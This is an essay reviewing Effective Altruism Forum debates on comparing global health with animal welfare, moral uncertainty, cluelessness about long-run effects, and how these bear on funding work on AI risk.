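Simnegar argued in the same thread that even a 10% chance that chickens are conscious would justify substantial funding. This is a multiplier argument, but it is sound because a child's life is worth the same whether or not hens can feel. Suppose campaigns do 100 times as much good as AMF if hens are conscious. A 10% chance of consciousness still makes them about ten times as good in expectation. To reject the argument, someone in Kaufman's position would have to be nearly certain that hens are not conscious or dispute the 100-fold estimate.

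### Hedonism and the value of a life

AGB's own doubt is about hedonism, which also affects the value of saving people. AGB has little idea whether the people their donations save will feel more pleasure than suffering, but is much more confident that those people want to live. If that wish didn't matter, most of AGB's reason for funding bed nets would disappear. So in a toy example, AGB gives hedonism a 50% chance of being true. Global health is worth 1 and animal welfare 500 if it is true, compared with 1,000 and 1 if it is false.

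Global health: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500.5

Animal welfare: 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 1 = 250.5

In AGB's example, global health wins by two to one, despite a 50% chance that hedonism is true and animal welfare is 500 times better. AGB invented these numbers and says that their real ones are messier. One commenter pointed out that the result depends entirely on assuming that global health gains more if hedonism is false than animal welfare gains if it is true. Global health wins only if saving lives is worth more than 500 times as much without hedonism as with it. Replacing the 500 with titotal's figure of 100 lowers this threshold to 100, and also reducing the chance of hedonism to 20% lowers it to about 26. AGB meant the 50% to be generous to animal welfare. The last supporter of animal welfare they had asked said 20% to 40%, and AGB's own figure is probably lower.

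Hedonism and its rivals don't share a unit, so it is hard to say what "worth 1,000 times as much" means here. Brian Tomasik's essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering, concludes that the problem has no solution when the uncertainty is moral, because combining the scales of different moral theories requires an arbitrary choice. That choice greatly affects the result. If you set the value of saving a life at 1 on both theories and keep AGB's ratios within each, the average value of animal welfare is 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 250 times the value of saving a life.

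St Jules was also once sceptical of such comparisons. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024), St Jules argues for measuring other animals' welfare in human units, because people understand what matters through their own experience. St Jules credits part of the idea to Derek Shiller of RP, who also discussed the question in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024). St Jules accepts that a human unit of pleasure and a human unit of satisfied desire may still not be comparable, so the proposal does not settle AGB's example, though it does more to settle the uncertainty about how much a hen feels.

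AGB doesn't think their own experience is a reliable enough starting point. Memory makes some pains seem worse afterwards and others milder, and AGB would change their view of how much a remembered agony mattered if they had good evidence that it had been painless. They can even imagine that their own suffering doesn't matter, in which case ratios that use it as the base would go to infinity. They described their values as "fog of war" and admitted to being out of their depth philosophically.

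### Comparing advocacy with advocacy

A few days later AGB made a more practical argument that reduces animal welfare's lead even if hedonism is true. Campaigns against cages are a form of advocacy, with much less certain results than AMF's bed nets, and AGB thinks advocates tend to heavily overrate those results. They argue that a donor who accepts that much uncertainty should compare the campaigns with advocacy for global health, not with AMF. Their example is Giving What We Can, which they fund. They estimate that an extra donation to it does about ten times as much good as giving directly, and another analyst estimated 13 times.

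AGB's other adjustment concerns future campaigns. titotal assumed that these would be 60% as effective as past ones, but Open Philanthropy expects about 20%, a third of that. Starting from titotal's lead of roughly 100:

100 / 10 / 3 ≈ 3.3

AGB accepts that animal welfare still wins under hedonism, and says they have no grounds to argue with anyone who donates on that basis. But a 3.3-fold lead is far easier to overturn than a 100-fold one, so the smaller figure helps AGB's case more than the two-envelopes argument does. In the toy example with a 50% chance of hedonism, global health now comes out ahead if saving lives is worth 3.3 times as much when hedonism is false.

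The tenfold cut is the weaker of the two. AGB has seen claimed multipliers of 5 to 20 for campaigns against lead poisoning, but hasn't checked them closely. Using those instead of 10 would make animal welfare's advantage anywhere from 1.7 to 6.7 times. Animal donors can also pay for persuasion. If $1 spent on recruiting donors to animal charities raised $10 for them, the cut would disappear, but the estimate would then depend on two uncertain kinds of advocacy instead of one.

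AGB left out some considerations they couldn't quantify. Some favor global health: campaigners can't ask hens whether they feel better, so mistakes are harder to notice, and a child who survives may go on to help other people. In favor of animal welfare, AGB thinks RP may have been cautious enough that its estimates will hold up better than most.

St Jules agreed with most of this reasoning but thought the starting figure was too low, because it undervalues pain relief compared with a year of healthy life. With pain weights ten times higher, as in Grilo's estimates, the lead would return to about 33. St Jules also argued that the case for helping animals does not weaken so much if hedonism is false, since chickens probably have desires too, and there is a decent chance that shrimp and insects do. If you measure a desire by how strongly it holds the attention, an animal's desire to escape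 severe pain could matter a lot.

AGB replied that they had once kept flinching during a dental procedure, even though they wanted to stay still, and had to have it redone, with more pain overall. The flinch had taken over their attention without being a preference in any ordinary sense. St Jules answered that this kind of reflexive attention needn't count, but that being unable to stop thinking about someone you love or are grieving for should. AGB suspected St Jules of favouring attention because it can be measured, like someone who looks for their keys under the streetlight because they can see there.

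They also disagree about what extreme pain shows. RP had used a thought experiment about a man called Tortured Tim to test how much of what matters is pleasure and suffering. AGB objects that severe pain also wrecks friendships, hobbies and everything else a person cares about, so you can't tell how much of the badness comes from the pain itself. AGB prefers the experience machine, a thought experiment about a machine that would give you a lifetime of pleasure in place of a real life. Many people would refuse to enter it, which suggests that they care about much more than how they feel.

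When AGB suspects that a calculation omits something morally important, they fall back on common sense, which makes them less willing to trade human lives for animal welfare. This is a reasonable safeguard against a bad model, but it is less useful in a dispute about animals, because many animal advocates think common sense is wrong on that subject.

The funding imbalance is still an argument for animal welfare. One commenter noted that you could discount animal-friendly theories heavily and still vote for animal welfare, because it has so little money. Another, who described their own views as human-friendly, did more or less that. Simnegar adds that $100m is only 0.02% of what Americans give to charity each year, and would not put everything into animals if trillions were at stake. But a lack of funding matters because it leaves better opportunities unfunded, and an estimate of what the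 next dollar achieves already includes this effect. Open Philanthropy's 20% is such an estimate, so a donor who accepts AGB's 3.3 shouldn't add a further bonus for neglect.

### Side effects on animals

That December, Vasco Grilo made a harsher charge in *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants* (2024). Grilo argued that people saved by charities go on to eat meat, so saving them might cause more suffering to animals than it adds in human happiness. For each person in Nigeria in 2022, Grilo counted about 1.1 farmed birds, 1.1 fish and other aquatic animals, and 4.1 shrimp, and estimated their combined suffering at 2.10 DALYs a year. Grilo valued a year of the person's own life at 0.908 DALYs, which made the harm 2.31 times the benefit. The same method gave ratios of 5.17 for India and 34.6 for China.

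Grilo wasn't confident that saving lives is harmful overall, because the animals' lives may improve over the coming decades and the effects on wild animals are unknown. Shrimp account for half of the Nigerian total, and if they feel nothing, the ratio drops to 1.12. If Grilo overstated the suffering tenfold, roughly the gap between the earlier pain weights and RP's, the ratios for both Nigeria and India fall well below 1. But Grilo thought the uncertainty was a reason for caution, and wanted GiveWell to explain why it ignores farmed animals and to support only programmes that do good in the near term after counting the effects on those animals.

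AGB replied that animal advocates are not GiveWell's audience, and that one charity is a poor tool for two goals. Giving $100 to a charity that is worse for people but kinder to animals will usually help both less than giving $90 to the best charity for people and $10 to the best one for animals. In general, suppose the compromise charity does a fraction h as much for people as the best human charity, and a fraction a as much for animals as the best animal charity. Some split beats it on both counts whenever

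h + a < 1

AGB allowed for exceptions where the human benefits are almost equal or the effect on animals is enormous. The first exception is narrow on Grilo's figures, which rate the best animal charities at more than 100 times GiveWell's top charities. If the ratio is exactly 100 and the harm to animals is 2.31 times the benefit to people, a donor can cancel the harm by moving $2.26 of every $100 to the animal charities. A human charity with no side effects would then be the better choice only if it gave people at least 97.7% as much benefit per dollar.

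Grilo accepted the $90 and $10 example, but said that the $90 could still go to a human charity with better effects on animals. The same arithmetic limits that option. Grilo also suggested that GiveWell could itself offset the harm, since it already makes moral choices for its donors, such as how much to value saving people of different ages. AGB would leave that decision to donors, and says the same about AMF's long-run side effects, since a donor who cared most about those would not have picked AMF.

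AGB also objects to the style of reasoning. AGB regards passing a drowning child because there are more children in the next pond as ordinary cause prioritisation, but objects to passing because the child might grow up to do bad things, and thinks that reasoning like this has done great harm in practice. A GiveWell employee, speaking personally, said they would reject any moral weights that made saving children harmful, even without a tight philosophical defence. Another commenter called this motivated reasoning. A further comment on *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants* pointed out that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't by itself avoid the problem, because quite different moral views can also count harm to animals against a donation.

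AGB asked why Grilo counted farmed animals but not wild ones. More people means more farmland and fewer wild animals, so if wild animals mostly suffer, counting them would tend to reverse Grilo's recommendations. Grilo replied that all animals should count, and had estimated that saving a life affects wild animals about 1,150 times as much as it affects people, without knowing whether the effect on wild animals was good or bad. Grilo thus largely conceded the point, since an effect of that size, in either direction, would far outweigh the effect on farmed animals.

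AGB concluded that anyone who will only support actions with no plausible chance of significant harm, and is honest about what could go wrong, will do nothing. AGB would rather pick a clear good and pursue it, or adopt the side effect as another goal and split the money between the two. Grilo had set a less strict standard, asking for programmes that do good on balance in the near term, so AGB's warning only partly applies to it.

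AGB has since returned to the two envelopes problem in a reply about insects. Someone had argued that if insect suffering has a 50% chance of being 10,000 times as important as human suffering and a 50% chance of being 0.0001 times as important, its expected importance is 5,000 times that of human suffering. AGB replied that the same argument works with "insect" and "human" swapped, which makes human suffering 5,000 times as important as insect suffering. Measuring everything in human units, as St Jules proposes, would break the tie in favour of insects, but a donor needs a reason to choose those units before relying on the 5,000 figure.

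## Longtermism, unknown long-run effects and AI risk

Saving a life has side effects beyond those on farmed animals. A child who survives malaria may later have children, but parents who expect their children to live may choose smaller families, so the population could grow or shrink as a result. A larger population might make more scientific discoveries but also emit more carbon. Over centuries these effects will probably outweigh the lives saved at the start, and there is no good reason to think they cancel out. Some longtermists conclude that donors can learn little from GiveWell's figures about how much good their donations do. AGB thinks AMF's donors can leave the far future out of their decision.

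### Simple and complex cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who set out the problem in 2016, distinguishes it from a more familiar one that she calls simple cluelessness. Helping an old lady across the road could, through a long chain of accidents, lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so could leaving her on the kerb. Every such story about one choice has an equally plausible counterpart about the other, so Greaves thinks we can give the two stories equal probabilities and ignore both.

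Complex cluelessness means having reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions and no principled way to weigh them. The reasons to think AMF increases the population don't mirror the reasons to think it reduces it, so they don't cancel out. The textbook response is to put a best-guess number on every effect and pick the option with the highest expected value. Greaves suspected that this misses something, though she admitted that everyday decisions have the same structure and few people find those troubling.

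Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, still uses best guesses but asks how easily more thought would change them. He ignores effects that no amount of thought could help predict, such as which way to wave your arms to prevent hurricanes. But he would expect an hour's thought, or a decade's, to change his estimate of whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the far future. That question also matters much more to AMF's total value than a more accurate count of the deaths it averts. Lewis therefore calls it "a grave mistake" to guess at the big questions while studying the small ones carefully, and thinks EA has probably made this mistake.

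He later gave an example with numbers. Count the measured benefit of a donation to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, as 1, and suppose its effect on conflict could be worth +10, 0 or −10. Lewis assigned no odds, but if the three are equally likely, the donation has an expected value of 1. A donor who could find out first would give in two of the cases and keep the money in the third:

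(11 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 4

Knowing the answer would be worth an extra 3, or three times the benefit that anyone had measured.

### AGB's dilemma

AGB replied that they "straightforwardly disagree" about how to spend the time. Their argument is a dilemma: either we can predict how our actions will change the far future, and so improve it, or we can't.

Suppose a donor studies AMF's long-run effects and concludes that it boosts growth in poor countries, that growth is one of the best ways to improve the far future, and that this matters far more than the children saved. AGB thinks this donor should forget about AMF and look for whatever raises growth the most. GiveWell picked AMF because it saves children cheaply, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were also the best way to do something else. AGB quotes an invented conversation in which a man argues that donating to the opera is the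 best way to promote the arts. When his friend says she mainly cares about human welfare, he says the opera is best for that too.

If we can't predictably make the far future better or worse, then neither can AMF, and its donors have no reason to count the far future for or against it. In both cases, donors can decide whether to give to AMF without working out its effects on later centuries.

In Lewis's example, if the effect on conflict turns out to be +10, the donor should look for a charity that sets out to prevent conflict. If it is −10, they should stop giving to GiveDirectly, but they have also found a surprisingly large influence on conflict that a better project might use. AGB said a large accidental benefit would interest them just as much as a large accidental harm, because either suggests "there are much better ways to do good". The donor keeps giving to GiveDirectly only in the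 middle case, where the research has changed nothing.

AGB conceded that a donor who wants to do the most good should be a longtermist if the future matters enormously compared with the present, we can predictably improve it, and we should judge actions broadly by their consequences. AGB called this true "but unexciting once made clear". People who fund bed nets mostly reject one of these premises, often the one about prediction. People who accept them all don't make AMF their main cause, so AGB couldn't see who the cluelessness argument was for.

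Lewis largely accepted this. AMF was only his worked example, and he agreed that longtermists can rule it out almost immediately. He wanted better thinking about long-run effects in general, which is compatible with the dilemma because a longtermist still has to know whether growth is good before paying for more of it. Lewis also mentioned people who promote contraception, or oppose abortion, and count the effects of population growth on only one side of the argument. AGB agreed that this was a problem but worried that talk of cluelessness leads people to look for projects with no risk of backfiring. Whenever somebody had offered AGB such a project, they thought the person had overlooked something, often an effect on population or the economy.

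The dilemma applies less to effects over the next few decades, which are easier to predict. When another reader asked about carbon emissions from the people AMF saves, AGB said such effects were worth monitoring but tended to be much smaller than the main benefit. The reader did not find that obvious, and neither of them gave figures.

### Undefined and incomparable values

The second half of the dilemma is easier to attack, because AGB treats "we can't say whether the effect is good or bad" as if it meant "the expected effect is zero". The same reader objected that under complex cluelessness there is no proper expectation, and a donor can't ignore an undefined number as they would a zero. AGB answered that the value of keeping the money is undefined for the same reason, so the problem is no reason to prefer one choice over the other.

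That is right, but it removes the case for AMF as well as the case against it. If the total value of both options is undefined, adding a saved child to one of them leaves that option's value undefined. AGB needs a further principle that lets donors set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. Philosophers have since proposed one, called bracketing, and argue that it favours near-term causes over longtermist ones. The main objection is that it can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

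Michael St Jules made a different objection, about a donor who can't settle on one set of probabilities and works with several. Each set gives an option a different expected value, so the option has a range of expected values. As an illustration, St Jules gave AMF a range of [−100, 100] and compared it with three alternatives whose ranges were [5, 50], [1, 1000] and [100, 105].

AGB suggested giving every option a score, with equal scores where the donor had no preference, and then choosing the highest. The three alternatives show why this fails. [100, 105] is better than [5, 50], because even its lowest value is above 50. [1, 1000] overlaps both, so unless one option does better under every single set of probabilities, it is neither better nor worse than either of them. If "neither better nor worse" means an equal score, then:

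score of [5, 50] = score of [1, 1000] = score of [100, 105]

But [100, 105] has to score higher than [5, 50]. Single numbers can't satisfy both requirements, so being unable to compare two options differs from finding them equally good.

AGB thought this sounded wrong and asked for a case where it felt natural. St Jules offered climate work, whose effects on wild animals are so uncertain that St Jules can't say whether it is better than doing nothing. Climate work plus torturing a dog is clearly worse than climate work alone. But the dog's suffering is tiny compared with the uncertainty about wild animals, so the combination still can't be compared with doing nothing. If climate work and doing nothing were exactly equal, adding the torture would make the combination worse than doing nothing.

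The example did not persuade AGB, who replied that donors must give their money to one charity or another or keep it, so "I don't know" isn't an available option. St Jules had already answered that forcing someone to pick doesn't reveal a ranking, since you can also force a person to pick among wrong answers. St Jules's argument is stronger. A donor who has to act needs some rule for choosing, but the rule can be "pick anything that nothing else beats", which a donor can follow without ranking every option.

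St Jules preferred all three alternatives to AMF because every value in their ranges is positive. The ranges alone don't justify that preference, since AMF's range reaches 100, well above the top of [5, 50], so it needs an extra rule. It also depends on real projects having ranges like these, and AGB doubts that any project is so safe.

### Is the uncertainty really that deep?

Lewis rejects the ranges altogether, because a single pessimistic set of probabilities can block any comparison. His example is a coin with an unknown bias. If you allow every chance of heads between 0 and 1 and refuse to say which are more likely, no number of tosses will narrow the range, because whatever the results, some starting opinion is strong enough to stay almost unchanged.

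He also points to forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019, knowing very little about the politics of the 27 countries involved. None did. On the Brier score, where lower is better, he got 0.02 for that question and about 0.23 across all his forecasts, while the median forecaster got about 0.32. A reader objected that answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which would make the median forecaster worse than a coin. But Lewis's scale seems to add up the errors on both outcomes:

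0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02

Always answering 50% then scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so Lewis and the median forecaster both did much better than chance. This is decent evidence that rough guesses about obscure politics a year ahead are better than refusing to guess, but weak evidence that the same holds for effects centuries from now, where, as Lewis accepts, nobody can check the answers.

Deep uncertainty is at least as much a problem for longtermists as it is for AGB. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whose abstract appears in the Forum post *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, concluded that no compelling decision theory supports EA's usual priorities once we take a long-term view and account for how uncertain we are. Others think such a sweeping conclusion must be mistaken. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the worry to radical scepticism about whether the outside world exists.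 *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* objects that total cluelessness would leave us unable to justify even learning more. AGB said that in the many EA debates about COVID they had followed, they had never seen anyone cite cluelessness as a reason to doubt that vaccines or faster testing were good.

AGB had also asked for one example, even a hypothetical one, of cluelessness changing a donation or a career. At least one has since appeared, in the discussion of *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*. A reader there said that Anthony DiGiovanni's series of essays on cluelessness had been "quite electrifying", and that without it they would have been significantly more likely to work on AI safety. They work on animal welfare, which had already interested them. So the argument did affect someone's choice, but it drew them away from a typical longtermist cause rather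 than from bed nets.

### What this means for AI risk

AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes a global catastrophe, including human extinction. AGB doesn't appear to have published a probability for this or ranked it against other causes, and their comment on Ngo's AI safety talk was about GDP. Their donations don't show what they think either, since a person can fund bed nets because they doubt that the risk is serious or because they doubt that their money would reduce it.

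The usual longtermist case for working on AI multiplies a small reduction in the chance of extinction by a vast number of future people. AGB's warning about multiplier arguments applies to this case if a donor is unsure whether people who don't yet exist count morally, because that doubt may also change what a child's life is worth. If the donor is unsure only about how many people the future will hold, the warning doesn't apply, and the donor has to decide whether to trust an estimate of such a small change in probability.

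The case for reducing a substantial near-term risk doesn't depend on longtermism. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, argued that people should first hear that AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and hear about the year 30,000 only afterwards, if at all. AGB's doubts about hedonism are no reason to discount this risk, because the people AI might kill want to live just as much as the people bed nets save.

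Alexander estimated the value of preventing extinction if only people now alive count. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing it saves about 7,000 lives on average, and saving that many through GiveWell's charities would cost about $30 million, or $4,300 each. A commenter compared this with a proposed fund that would look for projects able to cut existential risk by 0.01% for between $100 million and $1 billion. That is about $140 to $1,400 per life, which makes such projects 3 to 30 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, even when future people are not counted.

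However, the price is the fund's target, and nobody has shown that projects can meet it. AGB compared animal campaigns with advocacy for global health, and doing the same for AI work would divide its lead by ten, to between 0.3 and 3 times. AI work can also backfire, perhaps more easily than bed nets can.

The near-term case depends heavily on the size of the risk. One commenter on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* converted the chance of AI killing everyone within a century into average deaths per year. A 10% chance works out to 7 million, about 17 times the toll the commenter used for malaria. A 1% chance works out to 700,000, and a 0.1% chance to 70,000, well below the malaria figure. Another commenter noted that a longtermist would still put AI at or near the top if the risk were 0.1% over thirty years, while someone who gives less weight to later decades might not. This second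 commenter thought most arguments for a high figure were brittle, and said their own estimate came mainly from years of working on the problem.

Will MacAskill, replying to Alexander, doubted that the two groups would keep agreeing. People who care only about the present might decide that the benefits of advanced AI justify the risk, and try to build it faster. They would also have less reason to worry about a future in which humanity survives but AI locks in bad values. MacAskill preferred to promote longtermism itself, though not the stronger view that future generations come first.

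Since then, much of EA has moved towards AI. 80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. AGB's gifts to 80,000 Hours had ended in 2018, so they aren't evidence of what AGB thinks of the change. Forum user Michael Townsend was sceptical of it at first, but wrote a year later that he had got a lot of this wrong, given how fast AI was progressing and how much work remained.

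*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* describes a movement unsure of its direction, with some people expecting it to fade and others wanting to return to causes like global health. The post proposes that EA should instead help the whole transition to a world with AGI go well, including by working on the welfare of AI systems and on the danger that a few people use AI to seize power. The case for these projects depends less on preventing deaths in the next few decades than on how society develops afterwards. A donor who supports them for their long-run effects faces the first half of AGB's dilemma again, and has to believe that we can predict the far future well enough to improve it.
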